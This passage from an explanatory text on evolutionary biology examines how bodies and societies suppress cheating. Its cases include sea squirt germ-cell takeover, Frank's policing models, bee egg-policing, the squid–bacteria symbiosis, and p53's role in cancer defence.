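Cheats and normal types still lived together in seven of the eight fusing lines after 41 transfers, so cheating did not always lead to collapse. In one of these seven lines, the cheat had an advantage only while it was rare. In the eighth line, the cheat had an advantage at every frequency tested and completely replaced the normal type.

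Both strains passed through a one-cell spore at every transfer. In the fusing strain, colonies merged soon after the spores germinated, which gave mutants access to normal nuclei again. A one-cell bottleneck therefore protects a body only if other lineages do not enter it afterwards.

### Sea squirts that share a bloodstream

The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* is a much closer relative of ours, and its bodies can fuse too. It starts as a tadpole-like larva from a fertilised egg, settles on a surface and multiplies by budding to form a colony of genetically identical individuals that share blood vessels. New buds replace the old individuals every week, and germline stem cells migrate to the new bodies, where they make eggs and sperm.

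When two colonies grow into each other, the tips of their blood vessels either join or set off inflammation that keeps them apart. If they join, stem cells can cross from one colony to the other. In some pairs, one colony's cells then produce all the eggs and sperm in both. The losing colony keeps its body, but that body now supports the other colony's reproduction. Fentress and De Tomaso (2023), in *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*, saw this takeover in 15 per cent of the pairs they tested that could fuse.

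The takeover can continue after the two colonies are separated. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes colonies that researchers joined for a few days, separated and then followed through 15 weekly generations. The separated colonies went on producing offspring from the other colony's germ cells, and in a few cases all their offspring came from those cells.

Stoner, Rinkevich and Weissman (1999), in *Heritable germ and somatic cell lineage competitions in chimeric colonial protochordates*, used genetic markers to trace cell lineages in fused colonies. They found that the ranking of winners and losers was repeatable and heritable, so chance doesn't explain which lineage wins. Fentress and De Tomaso report that germ cells from a winning colony make eggs and sperm after transplantation into a losing one, while germ cells from a losing colony fail to do so in a winning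 one. The advantage is therefore in the germ cells themselves. Winning cells migrated faster in laboratory tests, although this doesn't establish that speed makes them win.

Hamilton's rule predicts a conflict here, as it does over who breeds in an insect family. If the two colonies are full siblings, a germ cell's relatedness is 0.5 to its own colony's offspring and 0.25 to the other's, so the germ cell spreads more of its genes if its own colony's offspring replace the other's.

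A separate germline does not protect colonial sea squirts from invading germ cells. It keeps out mutant cells that arise in the soma, but these invaders are already germ cells. The 2022 review by Howe and colleagues lists the travelling stem cells of colonial sea squirts among those that can make both soma and germline, but transplants by De Tomaso's laboratory indicate that the competing germ cells make only eggs and sperm.

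### Is refusing to fuse a form of enforcement?

Two colonies fuse if they share at least one version of a single gene region, *fuhc*, and reject each other if they share none. According to *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*, most populations have more than 300 versions. If 300 versions were equally common, two unrelated colonies would share one only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Two full siblings would share one 75 per cent of the time if their parents had four different versions between them.

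This keeps most non-relatives out, but some colonies are still not clonal. *High fusion rates among sibling Botryllus schlosseri recruits* (Colom Sanmartí, Spaulding and colleagues) cites laboratory tests in which about half of sibling pairs fused, and field surveys in which 10 to 20 per cent of colonies were genetically mixed.

Such recognition counts as enforcement only if it evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour. *Evolution of Allorecognition in the Tunicata* gives two possible explanations for why it evolved: it lets the pieces of a broken colony rejoin, or it limits stem-cell parasitism. Both could be true, since rejoining explains why fusing with one's own clone is beneficial and parasitism explains why fusing with anyone else is harmful. Stoner and colleagues showed that stem-cell parasitism occurs and is heritable, which supports the second explanation but does not prove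 that *fuhc* evolved in response to it.

Bastiaans and colleagues note that nearly all organisms that can fuse have some form of recognition, even though fusing has benefits such as larger size. *The Hydractinia cell atlas reveals cellular and molecular principles of cnidarian coloniality* describes a jellyfish relative whose recognition genes keep out the stem cells and germ cells of unrelated colonies. Recognition has evolved several times in animals, and protection against parasitism is a plausible shared reason. It therefore seems fair to count recognition as enforcement, at least in part.

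*fuhc* is a crude kind of enforcement, however, because it reflects kinship and not behaviour. A colony will fuse with a sibling whose germ cells take over, and will reject a harmless stranger. The gene also cannot stop a cheat that arises by mutation inside the colony, because the mutant has the same *fuhc* versions as every other cell.

Recognition also makes it harder to separate the effects of shared interests from those of enforcement. A mouse's cells are closely related because it grew from one egg and never fuses with another mouse, whereas a sea squirt's cells are closely related partly because its colony refuses to fuse with most other colonies. Attributing the sea squirt's cohesion entirely to relatedness would leave out the rejection that keeps relatedness high.

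### Comparisons across the tree of life

Experiments can separate cause from correlation, but they last only a few hundred generations. Comparisons between species cover hundreds of millions of years, with less control over other differences. In the main comparison on clonality, Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013) found that bodies whose cells can no longer live alone have evolved only through clonal growth. Groups that form when separate cells gather are also much simpler than clonal ones.

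The pattern fits the clonality argument, but clonality isn't the only difference between the two kinds of group. Wild *Dictyostelium* fruiting bodies have a relatedness of about 0.98, yet slime moulds have not evolved permanent bodies. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the remaining conflict. Another possible reason is that the amoebae feed and divide only while they live alone, so a mutation that ended solitary life would be fatal even in a perfect clone. The laboratory experiments show that low relatedness can undermine cooperation, but not that it prevented slime moulds from evolving permanent bodies.

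Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, compared 129 lineages of animals, plants, fungi and algae to look for further differences among organisms that already have permanent bodies. Their statistical models allowed for shared ancestry, since related species may be alike only because they inherited the same trait. They recorded a species as having a strict bottleneck if the literature contained no case of it reproducing by budding or splitting. They counted a germline as early if it separated before reproduction and adult stem cells made either soma or germline, but never both.

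Lineages with an early germline had more cell types for a given number of cells. A strict bottleneck made no detectable difference to the number of cells or cell types, although species with a strict bottleneck also tended to have an early germline.

Bottlenecks may still matter. All the lineages in the comparison had permanent bodies, which have evolved only through clonal growth, so the study compared organisms that always go through a bottleneck with organisms that sometimes skip it. Some organisms that seem to skip it, such as branching plants, may have hidden bottlenecks like those of snowflake yeast. And a species that rarely reproduces by splitting may seem to always go through a bottleneck only because nobody has seen it split.

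The link between an early germline and more cell types disappears when animals are excluded. The reconstruction of ancestral species suggests that early germlines evolved only once among the animals in the data, which means that many of the species are not independent evidence. The other origin was in the algae related to *Volvox*, where no comparable rise in complexity followed. With so few origins, some other animal trait could explain the link.

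The reconstruction places early germlines before the increases in cell types, which is consistent with early germlines causing those increases. But an early germline could have helped in ways other than reducing conflict. Once the germline has separated, other cells no longer need to keep the ability to make eggs and sperm, so they may be freer to specialise. Body plan could also produce the correlation. In an animal built from repeated units, each unit needs stem cells that can make everything, including a germline, and adding units increases the number of cells without adding new types.

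### Animals that lack the usual safeguards

According to the 2022 review, sea stars, sea cucumbers and many segmented worms can also reproduce by splitting or budding, as *Hydra* and some flatworms do. Some segmented worms can grow a germline even from a fragment without gonads. Because such abilities are widespread, Howe and colleagues suggest that the earliest animals had neither a strict bottleneck nor an early germline. But those animals were small and probably went through a bottleneck fairly often, which would have limited conflict.

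These cases leave only a weaker version of the clonality argument, in which clonal growth and an occasional bottleneck are enough. According to the 2024 comparison, animals that never go through a bottleneck are rare and have not given rise to large groups. But they are a poor test of the argument because they also lack sex, which could explain their failure just as well.

Apart from cancer, nearly all known cheating by cells in permanent bodies comes from organisms that fuse, namely sea squirts, fungi and red algae. Fusion may be more dangerous than skipping a bottleneck because the incoming lineage differs at many genes and may have inherited a competitive advantage, whereas a new mutant usually differs at one gene and has inherited no such advantage. But fused colonies are easier to study, since genetic markers readily distinguish two colonies, while a mutant lineage inside one *Hydra*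 is hard to find.

Enforcement could also explain why these animals stay intact. Howe and colleagues compare them with honeybees. Queens mate with many males, so relatedness in a hive is fairly low, yet few workers reproduce, partly because other workers remove the eggs they lay. They suggest that confining stem cells to particular places in the body may restrain cell lineages in a similar way, though they doubt that enforcement could have suppressed conflict well enough to produce permanent bodies in the first place. To test whether confinement has this effect, researchers would need to track mutant lineages in *Hydra* or asexual flatworms over many rounds of budding or splitting, and see whether they spread faster when stem cells are no longer confined.

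## What counts as enforcement, and when it evolves

Keeping stem cells in one part of the body may hold back selfish lineages, but it may have evolved for an unrelated reason, such as keeping the cells near the signals they need. Whether it counts as enforcement depends on the definition. The most widely applicable one comes from *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019), a review that covers cooperation from genes to partnerships between species. It defines enforcement as an action that reduces selfish behaviour among cooperating partners and that evolved at least partly because it did so. Selfish behaviour is behaviour that benefits whoever performs it and reduces what the others get from the partnership.

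The definition also has a mathematical form. Take one member of a group with *n* partners. Let *z*ᵢ be how selfishly partner *i* behaves, and *β*ᵢ how much that partner's behaviour matters to the member. The selfishness that the member experiences is

*y* = *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*z*ₙ

A trait enforces cooperation if *y* falls as the member increases *a*, the amount it invests in the trait. Selection favours the trait if the member or its relatives gain more from the fall in *y* than the member loses by investing in the trait.

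A member can lower *y* by changing the *β*s, which Ågren and colleagues call partner choice, or by changing the *z*s, which they call partner manipulation. Suppose a member deals equally with two partners whose selfishness is 0.2 and 0.6, so that *y* is 0.4. If it deals with the less selfish partner three-quarters of the time, *y* falls to 0.3. If it keeps dealing equally with both but halves the more selfish partner's selfishness, *y* falls to 0.25. A bumblebee is choosing partners when it abandons a plant with too little nectar. Workers of the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* manipulate a partner when they hold down a nestmate that is challenging the breeding female. The review also lists programmed cell death under partner choice. This fits because a dead cell's *β* is zero for all its neighbours.

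### Is the definition too broad?

Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, agreed that enforcement matters but objected to this use of the word. They argued that in everyday language, enforcement means "manipulation by force" that benefits the actor at the receiver's expense. They also thought it essential to distinguish between getting others to cooperate by harming them and getting them to cooperate by helping them.

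In their published reply, Ågren and colleagues pointed out that the everyday definition would include predators and parasites, which have no cooperation to protect. Harm and help can also have the same effect on cooperation. For example, a host can increase the share of useful microbes in its gut by feeding them or by poisoning the others.

The reply succeeds on the first point but goes a little too far on the second, because harm and help can have the same effect while using very different amounts of resources. When nearly everyone cooperates, rewarding the cooperators takes far more resources than punishing the few cheats. That matters in a body, where cheats are usually rare. The difference justifies distinguishing two kinds of enforcement, but not reserving the word for one of them.

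More awkwardly, the definition depends on history. Legumes house bacteria in their roots that supply them with nitrogen, and they cut off roots whose bacteria supply none. This response may not have evolved as a sanction against cheats, because plants in general let unproductive roots die, and they probably did so before any of them housed such bacteria. If legumes only inherited the response, Ågren and colleagues would call it by-product enforcement, which limits selfishness without having evolved to do so. If selection later refined it because it kept the bacteria cooperative, it became enforcement proper. We can't tell which happened just by observing legumes today.

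### Does a single-cell bottleneck count?

Two traits that the review counts as enforcement closely resemble a bottleneck. Mitochondria are inherited from a single parent, and some fungus-farming termites pass only one strain of their fungus to the next generation. Both traits keep rival lineages from meeting. A single-cell bottleneck does the same for the cells of a body, so it would also be enforcement if it had evolved even partly to limit conflict. It more likely evolved for other reasons, such as the requirements of sexual reproduction, which would make it by-product enforcement at most.

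The philosopher Ellen Clarke has proposed an account of biological individuality in which a mechanism's evolutionary history doesn't matter. *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality* (Sterner, 2015), which criticises the account, describes it as defining an individual as anything that has two kinds of mechanism. Policing mechanisms reduce selection among the object's own parts, and demarcation mechanisms increase its ability to take part in selection between objects. A bottleneck does both, because it moves genetic variation from within bodies to between them. On Clarke's account, it is therefore a policing mechanism whatever it evolved for.

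This makes sense if the aim is to say what an individual is. It is much less helpful for comparing shared interests with enforcement, because it counts clonality as a kind of policing. The comparison needs a definition under which a body can have shared interests without enforcement, so the bottleneck is better classed with shared interests. Inheritance from one parent is harder to classify. It gives the mitochondria in a cell shared interests, but if the review is right about its origin, the nucleus imposes them.

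### Frank's model of mutual policing

The standard model of when policing evolves comes from Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*. It starts with a group that has no policing. Each member has an inherited level of competitiveness, *z*, and the group average is *z̄*. A member's reproductive success is

*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*)

The first factor is the member's share of the group's resources. A member twice as competitive as the average gets twice the average share. The second factor is the group's success, which falls as competition increases.

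Suppose everyone has the same *z*, and a mutation makes its carriers slightly more competitive. For each unit of extra competitiveness, a carrier gains (1 − *z*)/*z* from taking a larger share. But its relatives in the group tend to carry the mutation too, so the group average rises by *r* units, and each unit of that rise costs the carrier 1/*z*. Gain and loss balance when 1 − *z* = *r*, so competitiveness settles at

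*z* = 1 − *r*

For clones, *z* is 0. For full siblings in a large group, it is 0.5, and since group success is 1 − *z*, the group loses half of what it could have produced. Relatedness here includes a member's relatedness to itself, so in a group of *n* non-relatives, *r* is 1/*n* rather than zero.

Now let members invest an amount *a* in policing, at a cost *c* per unit. In the version that Frank (2003) gives in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, leaving out a separate cost of competing, success becomes

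*w* = (1 − *ca*)[*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*][1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

where *ā* is the group's average investment. Members divide a fraction *ā* of the resources equally and compete for the rest, and only the competition that escapes policing harms the group.

When policing is rare, a member that starts to police gives up a fraction *c* of its success per unit. Its success was only *r*, so it loses *cr*. Each unit of policing across the group restores 1 − *r* of group success, which is worth *r*(1 − *r*) to the member once relatedness is taken into account. Policing therefore spreads if *r*(1 − *r*) is greater than *cr*, or more simply if

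*c* < 1 − *r*

Policing spreads more easily among distant relatives than among close ones, because distant relatives compete so hard that a group member has little to lose by policing and a lot to regain.

Policing can also change how competitive a group's members are. If being competitive does a member no direct harm, Frank finds that competitiveness often rises as policing becomes stricter, because members put more effort into evading the policing. The group works well, but its members are more competitive than they were before policing evolved, and would do enormous damage if policing stopped. Frank compares them to deep-sea fish, which burst when brought to the surface. If competing does harm members directly, strict policing can make them less competitive, because they no longer gain anything in return.

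Group members are unlikely to share policing equally. In a follow-up, Frank (1996) let members differ in strength. Even small differences led the stronger members to do most of the policing, because the same effort takes a smaller share of their resources.

### What happens when the assumptions change

In Frank's model, members of less successful groups give up less by policing, and members of a ruined group give up almost nothing because they have almost nothing. This assumption makes it easier for policing to evolve, but it isn't obviously realistic, since chasing a rival may take as much energy in a poor group as in a rich one.

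If policing instead costs a fixed amount *c*, the *r* on the cost side disappears and the condition becomes *c* < *r*(1 − *r*). The table compares the two conditions for large families and for a group of 20 non-relatives.

| Group | *r* | Competitiveness without policing | Policing spreads if *c* is below (Frank's cost) | Policing spreads if *c* is below (fixed cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
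| Full siblings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 20 non-relatives | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With a fixed cost of 0.1, policing spreads only if relatedness is between about 0.11 and 0.89. At higher relatedness there is too little competition to suppress, and at lower relatedness too little of the benefit reaches the policing individual or its relatives. This calculation is simplified, but it agrees with *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, in which El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) relaxed Frank's assumption about costs and found that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

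They also dropped the assumption that policing repairs all the harm selfishness does to the group, and found that complete policing could then no longer evolve. In a group that did police completely, competing would gain members nothing but still do some harm, so selection would reduce it. Once little competition was left, policing would do more harm than good, and selection would reduce policing too.

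Policing is less likely to evolve in large groups. It is also less likely to evolve when relatives compete with each other, because a more productive group may only crowd out its own kin. El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing persists more easily than it evolves. A species may therefore keep a form of policing that could not evolve under its current conditions.

Brandvain and Wade's *The evolution of competition and policing* (2007) replaced Frank's smoothly varying traits with explicit genes in families of full and half-siblings. In this model, populations could settle into stable mixtures of police and "civilians", individuals that benefit from policing without doing any. New mutations can eventually move such a mixture to Frank's end point, but this takes on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate, or about 10 billion generations at a rate of one in 100,000.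 Frank's equilibrium is therefore a better guide to the direction of selection than to the current state of any species.

None of these results explains policing in a body, because the model predicts that clones don't compete and so don't evolve policing. The model leaves out mutation. Ågren and colleagues built a separate model in which a body of *N* cells starts as a clone and each cell division has a small chance, *μ*, of producing a mutation that causes a fatal cancer. A trait that makes would-be cancer cells kill themselves starts to spread once *Nμ*, the expected number of such mutations per body, exceeds the fraction by which the trait reduces the body's reproductive success. Their estimate of *μ*, about one in nine million, is largely guesswork. With that estimate, a trait that reduces reproductive success by 5 per cent spreads in bodies of more than about 450,000 cells.

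### When a group can be treated as an individual

Biologists disagree about whether a group can have adaptations of its own. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) looked for the conditions under which it can.

The Price equation splits the effect of natural selection on a gene into two parts. The first is the tendency of groups with more copies of the gene to reproduce more, and the second is the tendency of carriers to reproduce more than the other members of their own group. Selection between groups exists whenever the first part isn't zero. Group adaptation also requires that selection shape the group as if it were trying to maximise its own reproduction.

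Gardner and Grafen listed six links between selection and optimisation to make "as if" precise. One is that if every group is doing as well as it can, no gene should change in frequency. This fails in ordinary groups because a gene for competing with groupmates can spread even when every group is doing equally well.

All six links hold if groups are clones. Four hold if groups are not clones but something fully represses competition inside them. The two that fail concern groups that all fall equally short of the optimum. Some rare mutation could always improve clonal groups and spread, but there may be no such mutation in mixed groups, so the population can stay below the optimum. The likely reason is that improving a mixed group might require several members to change at once, and a rare mutant's groupmates lack its mutation. Okasha and Paternotte reply in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism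 and Contextual Analysis* that these links can be understood in two ways, with different implications.

Gardner and Grafen's model had no separate classes of breeders and helpers, so it left out the insect colonies for which biologists coined the word "superorganism". *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) added a queen and workers that never reproduce. All six links then hold, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes affect what the colony does, the workers need only be related to the queen to some degree, not clones, because a colony with one breeder has no selection inside it. The model assumes the workers are sterile, but in many real colonies they can still lay eggs.

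Gardner and Grafen also concluded that policing is not a group adaptation, even though it benefits the group. It evolves while members are still competing, when the group does not yet qualify as an individual, so it is an adaptation of the members that do it.

A body's defences against cancer, by contrast, can be adaptations of the body, because a gene such as *TP53* spreads through the success of whole bodies. But Gardner and Grafen deliberately excluded new mutations from their model, and these defences exist to protect against such mutations. A real body therefore meets their conditions only approximately, and how closely depends partly on how well its defences work.

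### Policing among bees and wasps

A worker bee or wasp can have sons without mating, which gives her a way to cheat. Her relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons. To another worker's sons it is 0.125 + 0.25/*m*, where *m* is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. That is 0.375 with one mate, 0.25 with two, and 0.15 with ten. Frank's figures are all twice as high because he measures relatedness to males on a different scale.

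A worker therefore spreads more of her genes by replacing one of the queen's sons with her own, however often the queen has mated. If the queen has mated with more than two males, the worker also gains when she destroys another worker's egg and one of the queen's takes its place.

Honeybee queens mate with many males. In experiments published in 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed that honeybee workers recognise and remove eggs laid by other workers. Frank reports that workers sometimes produce many of the males in species whose queens mate once, but rarely do so in species whose queens mate many times. If kinship worked only by making relatives restrain themselves, we would expect the opposite.

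The most direct evidence comes from measurements of egg removal across related species of bees and wasps, published by Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks in 2006. According to Ågren and colleagues, fewer workers have active ovaries in species that remove worker-laid eggs more effectively. A comparison of figs and their pollinating wasps gave a similar result. Wasps more often carry pollen if their fig species more readily aborts fruit containing the young of wasps that failed to pollinate. Both results are correlations, so other differences between the species could contribute, but they link the strength of enforcement, not just its presence, to the amount of cheating.

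Yet egg-eating, the best-known example of policing, may not have begun as enforcement in the strict sense. A worker who eats another worker's egg benefits immediately, because a more closely related brother replaces a nephew. Cooperation improves only later, once selection has produced workers that no longer lay, so that improvement can't explain why egg-eating first evolved. Ågren and colleagues allow an exception where policing also affects a conflict over the colony's sex ratio, since cooperation may then improve immediately. Either way, selection could later have refined egg-eating because it improved cooperation.

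Enforcement can also fail or come too late. Some lineages of honeybee workers lay eggs that escape removal, and these lineages can destroy whole colonies. In certain stingless bees, each female larva can determine whether she becomes a queen or a worker. About a fifth become queens, far more than the colony needs, and the workers kill the surplus queens as soon as they emerge. Honeybees avoid most of this waste by raising queens in special cells that the workers control, so larvae in ordinary cells cannot become queens.

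### A squid and its bacteria

The bobtail squid *Euprymna scolopes* keeps glowing bacteria, *Vibrio fischeri*, in a light organ. Their light probably helps hide the squid's shadow on moonlit nights. The partners are unrelated, and each young squid picks up its bacteria from the sea instead of inheriting them. Producing light uses a bacterium's energy, and a single mutation can turn it off. A dark mutant could live on the squid's nutrients while other bacteria produce the light.

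The squid usually prevents this. It has several ways of admitting *V. fischeri* and keeping other species out, and its enzymes produce substances that harm bacteria that don't glow. Ågren and colleagues say these defences eliminate nearly all selfish behaviour, and conclude that enforcement alone can produce an alliance as cooperative as a single individual.

Their model illustrates how little enforcement this might take. Without enforcement, dark mutants spread if the fitness a bacterium loses by glowing exceeds *r*, the relatedness among the bacteria, times the risk that an unlit squid gets eaten. Relatedness matters because a bacterium that stays dark endangers its relatives in the same squid. With values chosen for illustration, glowing lowers fitness by 0.25, relatedness is 0.1 and the risk is 0.75. Dark mutants take over because 0.1 × 0.75 is only 0.075. But if the squid can inflict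 a penalty of up to 1, less than a fifth of that is enough to make glowing the better strategy. If full enforcement lowers the squid's fitness by 0.05, the squid benefits from enforcing more whenever over 7 per cent of its bacteria would otherwise be dark.

In the model, successful enforcement can undermine itself. When every bacterium glows, the squid gains nothing from its defences, so selection weakens them and dark mutants can return. A steady supply of dark bacteria, from mutation or seawater, prevents this by keeping the defences useful.

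"Enforcement alone" may be a slight exaggeration, though. Ågren and colleagues base their relatedness value on the light organ's six chambers, with one or two founding cells in each. Relatedness is low across the whole organ, but the bacteria within a chamber must be close to clonal, which limits how often dark and glowing strains compete directly. The squid therefore seems to combine penalties with something like a bottleneck. It still needs enforcement, because the bacteria aren't related to the squid and a chamber founded by a single dark cell would be entirely dark.

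### Is enforcement central?

Enforcement applies more widely than kinship. The review finds enforcement at every level from genomes to partnerships between species, whereas kinship can't explain why bacteria glow for a squid or why a wasp pollinates a fig.

Some of the support for calling enforcement central is weaker than it looks. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only systems in which someone has looked for enforcement. Effective enforcement is also hard to notice because it leaves so little cheating to see, so the survey could overstate or understate how common enforcement is. They built models to get around this problem, and enforcement evolved under some conditions in all of them. But they gave each model a trait that reduces selfishness, then worked out how little it must harm its bearer's fitness in order to evolve. It is not very surprising that enforcement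 evolves when it is effective and does little harm to fitness. The models can't show how often such a trait arises in real organisms.

Enforcement also has to benefit the individual that carries it out or its relatives. The squid gains directly, but a cell that kills itself can gain only through its relatives, so this kind of enforcement cannot evolve without kinship. Ågren and colleagues accept that, in this sense, kin selection and enforcement are not independent explanations.

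Their model of early life shows how shared interests and enforcement can depend on each other. Self-copying molecules share a primitive cell, and each can copy itself faster at the others' expense. Their common interest in the cell's survival is too weak to stop them, and selfishness settles at 1 − *r*, as in Frank's model. But it is strong enough to favour molecules that hold the others back, provided that doing so reduces their own fitness by less than a certain amount. Without a benefit to the cell from reduced conflict, such policing could spread only if *r* were greater than 1, which is impossible.

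Bodies depend even more on kinship. Enforcement can make a bacterium glow for a squid, but permanent sterility, like that of a liver cell, has evolved only among relatives.

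## Checks inside the cell: repair, arrest and cell death

Worker bees, squid and fig trees enforce cooperation by other organisms. A body cell also has internal checks on itself, and a mutant cell has to get past these before other cells help stop it.

Suppose ultraviolet light damages one of a skin cell's *RAS* genes, whose proteins relay signals to divide. If the damage becomes a permanent mutation, the protein may signal all the time, whether or not the skin needs new cells.

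### From damage to cell death

The earliest check is DNA repair. Enzymes cut out the damaged stretch and fill the gap by copying the opposite strand. The damage becomes a mutation only if the cell copies its DNA before the enzymes finish. *The Yin-Yang of DNA Damage Response* reports that mice without DDB2, a protein that recognises this kind of damage, get more skin cancers from ultraviolet light than normal mice. Their cells are also less able to stop dividing permanently, so poor repair may not explain all the extra tumours. People who inherit faults in the same repair system have xeroderma pigmentosum and often develop skin cancer as children. People with Lynch syndrome inherit a fault in a different system, which corrects DNA copying errors, and their risk rises mainly for bowel and womb cancer.

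Repair takes time, which p53 can provide by halting division. Cells normally contain little p53 because a protein called MDM2 marks it for destruction. After DNA damage, p53 builds up and switches on several genes. One encodes p21, which blocks the enzymes that start DNA copying. Another encodes MDM2, which lowers the level of p53 again. According to *The Molecular Interplay Between p53-Mediated Ferroptosis and Non-Coding RNAs in Cancer*, slight or brief damage generally causes a pause, intense or lasting damage causes a permanent stop, and irreparable damage causes death. Too much p53 is also dangerous. *Senescence and Apoptosis* notes that mouse embryos without MDM2 die early because nothing restrains their p53.

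If repair fails, the overactive growth gene can itself trigger the next check. When mouse embryo cells make mutant RAS protein, their p53 rises and they permanently stop dividing, according to *Breathing new insights into the role of mutant p53 in lung cancer*. The cells remain alive in this state, which biologists call senescence.

A mutant that keeps dividing will eventually reach a limit set by its telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten with each division, and once they are too short, the exposed ends set off the same p53 response as damaged DNA. Human connective-tissue cells in a dish usually stop after about 50 doublings. Fifty doublings of one cell would produce about a quadrillion cells, far more than a body contains, but the limit is tighter in practice. A cell has often divided many times before it mutates, and many tumour cells die, so a tumour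 needs extra divisions to reach a given size. Most cancers get round the limit by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres.

Forced differentiation turns a dividing cell into a specialised one that no longer divides. Ågren and colleagues report that many tumour-promoting mutations in blood stem cells also make those cells more likely to specialise. Healthy stem cells then replace the mutant lineage. p53 also helps regulate specialisation, though its role in arrest and cell death is better understood.

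Finally, the cell can kill itself through apoptosis, or programmed cell death. p53 switches on the gene for PUMA, a protein that disables the cell's survival proteins, and enzymes then take the cell apart. Brennan, Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combined absence of TRP53 target genes ZMAT3, PUMA and p21* by treating mouse thymus cells with etoposide, a drug that damages DNA. After 24 hours, fewer than 40 per cent of normal cells were alive, compared with more than 80 per cent of cells without PUMA. When the group withheld growth factors instead, cells with and without PUMA survived about equally well, so cells also have ways of dying that don't depend on p53.

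Arrest and death are partly alternatives. *Role of p53 in the Regulation of Cellular Senescence* reports that the protein p21 blocks some of the enzymes that carry out cell death, and that senescent cells die if researchers remove p21.

### Mice without p53

Brennan and colleagues also kept 14 mice without the p53 gene and 12 normal mice. All 14 mutants developed tumours, between 83 and 424 days of age. None of the normal mice did, although all were at least 438 days old when the study ended. Donehower and colleagues had published similar results in 1995 for two strains of mice, including animals with one working copy of the gene. The table gives their figures as reported in *Stochastic modelling of tumorigenesis in p53 deficient mice* (Mao, Lindsay and colleagues, 1998).

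| Working copies of the p53 gene | Tumours, strain 129/Sv | Median time to tumour | Tumours, mixed strain | Median time to tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8% | over 104 weeks | 11% | over 104 weeks |
| One | 47% | 67 weeks | 40% | 76 weeks |
| None | 100% | 13 weeks | 100% | 19 weeks |

The first mice without p53 surprised researchers by developing normally, according to *Li-Fraumeni syndrome*, a 1997 review. But mice without p53 soon get tumours.

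Removing p53 later in life has a similar effect. *Timed Somatic Deletion of p53 in Mice Reveals Age-Associated Differences* describes deleting the gene in mice aged three, six or 12 months. Tumours typically appeared when the mice were 305, 323 and 529 days old, or roughly 215, 140 and 165 days after the deletion. The shorter delay in the two older groups could mean that their cells had already gained mutations that p53 had kept in check.

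Losing p53 does not by itself make a cell cancerous. Mao and colleagues tested a model in which a cell becomes cancerous after a fixed number of mutations, with the loss of each copy of p53 counting as one. They set the mutation rate so that about a tenth of normal mice would get tumours. The model then predicted that every mouse without p53 would have about 33,000 tumours by 16 weeks if cancer required three mutations, and about 550 if it required four. Real mice without p53 usually have one or two. A model in which losing p53 makes other cancer-promoting mutants appear about ten times as often fits much better. However, it counts only mutants that survive, so it doesn't show whether p53 mostly prevents mutations or mostly kills the cells that have them.

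### Which of p53's functions matters most?

p53 arrests and kills damaged cells, but experiments suggest that the loss of these functions only partly explains why mice without p53 get cancer. *The Multifaceted p21 (Cip1/Waf1/CDKN1A) in Cell Differentiation, Migration and Cancer Therapy* reports that mice had no tumours by the age of 500 days even though they lacked p21, p53's main means of arresting cells, and PUMA and NOXA, its main means of killing them. *Zinc Metallochaperones as Mutant p53 Reactivators* describes mice with an altered p53 that cannot trigger arrest, senescence or death but still regulates genes involved in metabolism. These mice also avoided the early tumours that mice without p53 get.

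Brennan and colleagues removed p21 and PUMA from mice, together with ZMAT3, a protein that p53 also switches on and that affects how cells edit the RNA copies of their genes. Nearly half of these mice had tumours by 500 days, far more than normal mice but well below the rate in mice without p53. The group concludes that p53 protects the body through several overlapping processes, including coordinating DNA repair.

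Killing damaged cells can do harm. Repeated doses of radiation give normal mice lymphomas of the thymus, but mice without PUMA, a protein that helps trigger cell death, are highly resistant to these tumors. This is probably because radiation kills so many thymus cells in a normal mouse that the survivors have to divide repeatedly to replace them, which gives mutant cells more chances to arise and spread.

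### People with one faulty copy

People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome have inherited one faulty copy of *TP53*, the gene for p53, so each of their cells starts with only one working copy. Among 415 carriers from 214 French families, 22 per cent had developed cancer by age five and 41 per cent by 18, according to *Medical guidelines for Li–Fraumeni syndrome 2019, version 1.1*. In an American study cited there, half the women had developed cancer by 31 and half the men by 46. *Whole-body MRI within a surveillance program for carriers* puts the lifetime risk at nearly 100 per cent for women and 73 per cent for men, a difference researchers usually attribute to breast cancer. *Characterisation of heritable TP53-related cancer syndrome in Sweden* cites an estimate that carriers develop cancer at nearly 24 times the rate of the general population.

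The older figures probably exaggerate the risk for a typical carrier, because doctors first recognised the syndrome in families with many early cancers and wider testing has since found milder cases. *TP53 p.R181H is enriched in the Swedish cohort (SWEP53)* compares ten carriers of one milder variant in an American database with carriers of other variants. The ten developed their first cancers at an average age of 37, while the others developed theirs at 25 on average.

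### Genes that make cheating costly

A mutation that speeds up division and thereby triggers cell death affects two traits at once, which biologists call pleiotropy. Pleiotropy can protect cooperation if the mutation that makes a cell cheat also takes away something the cell needs.

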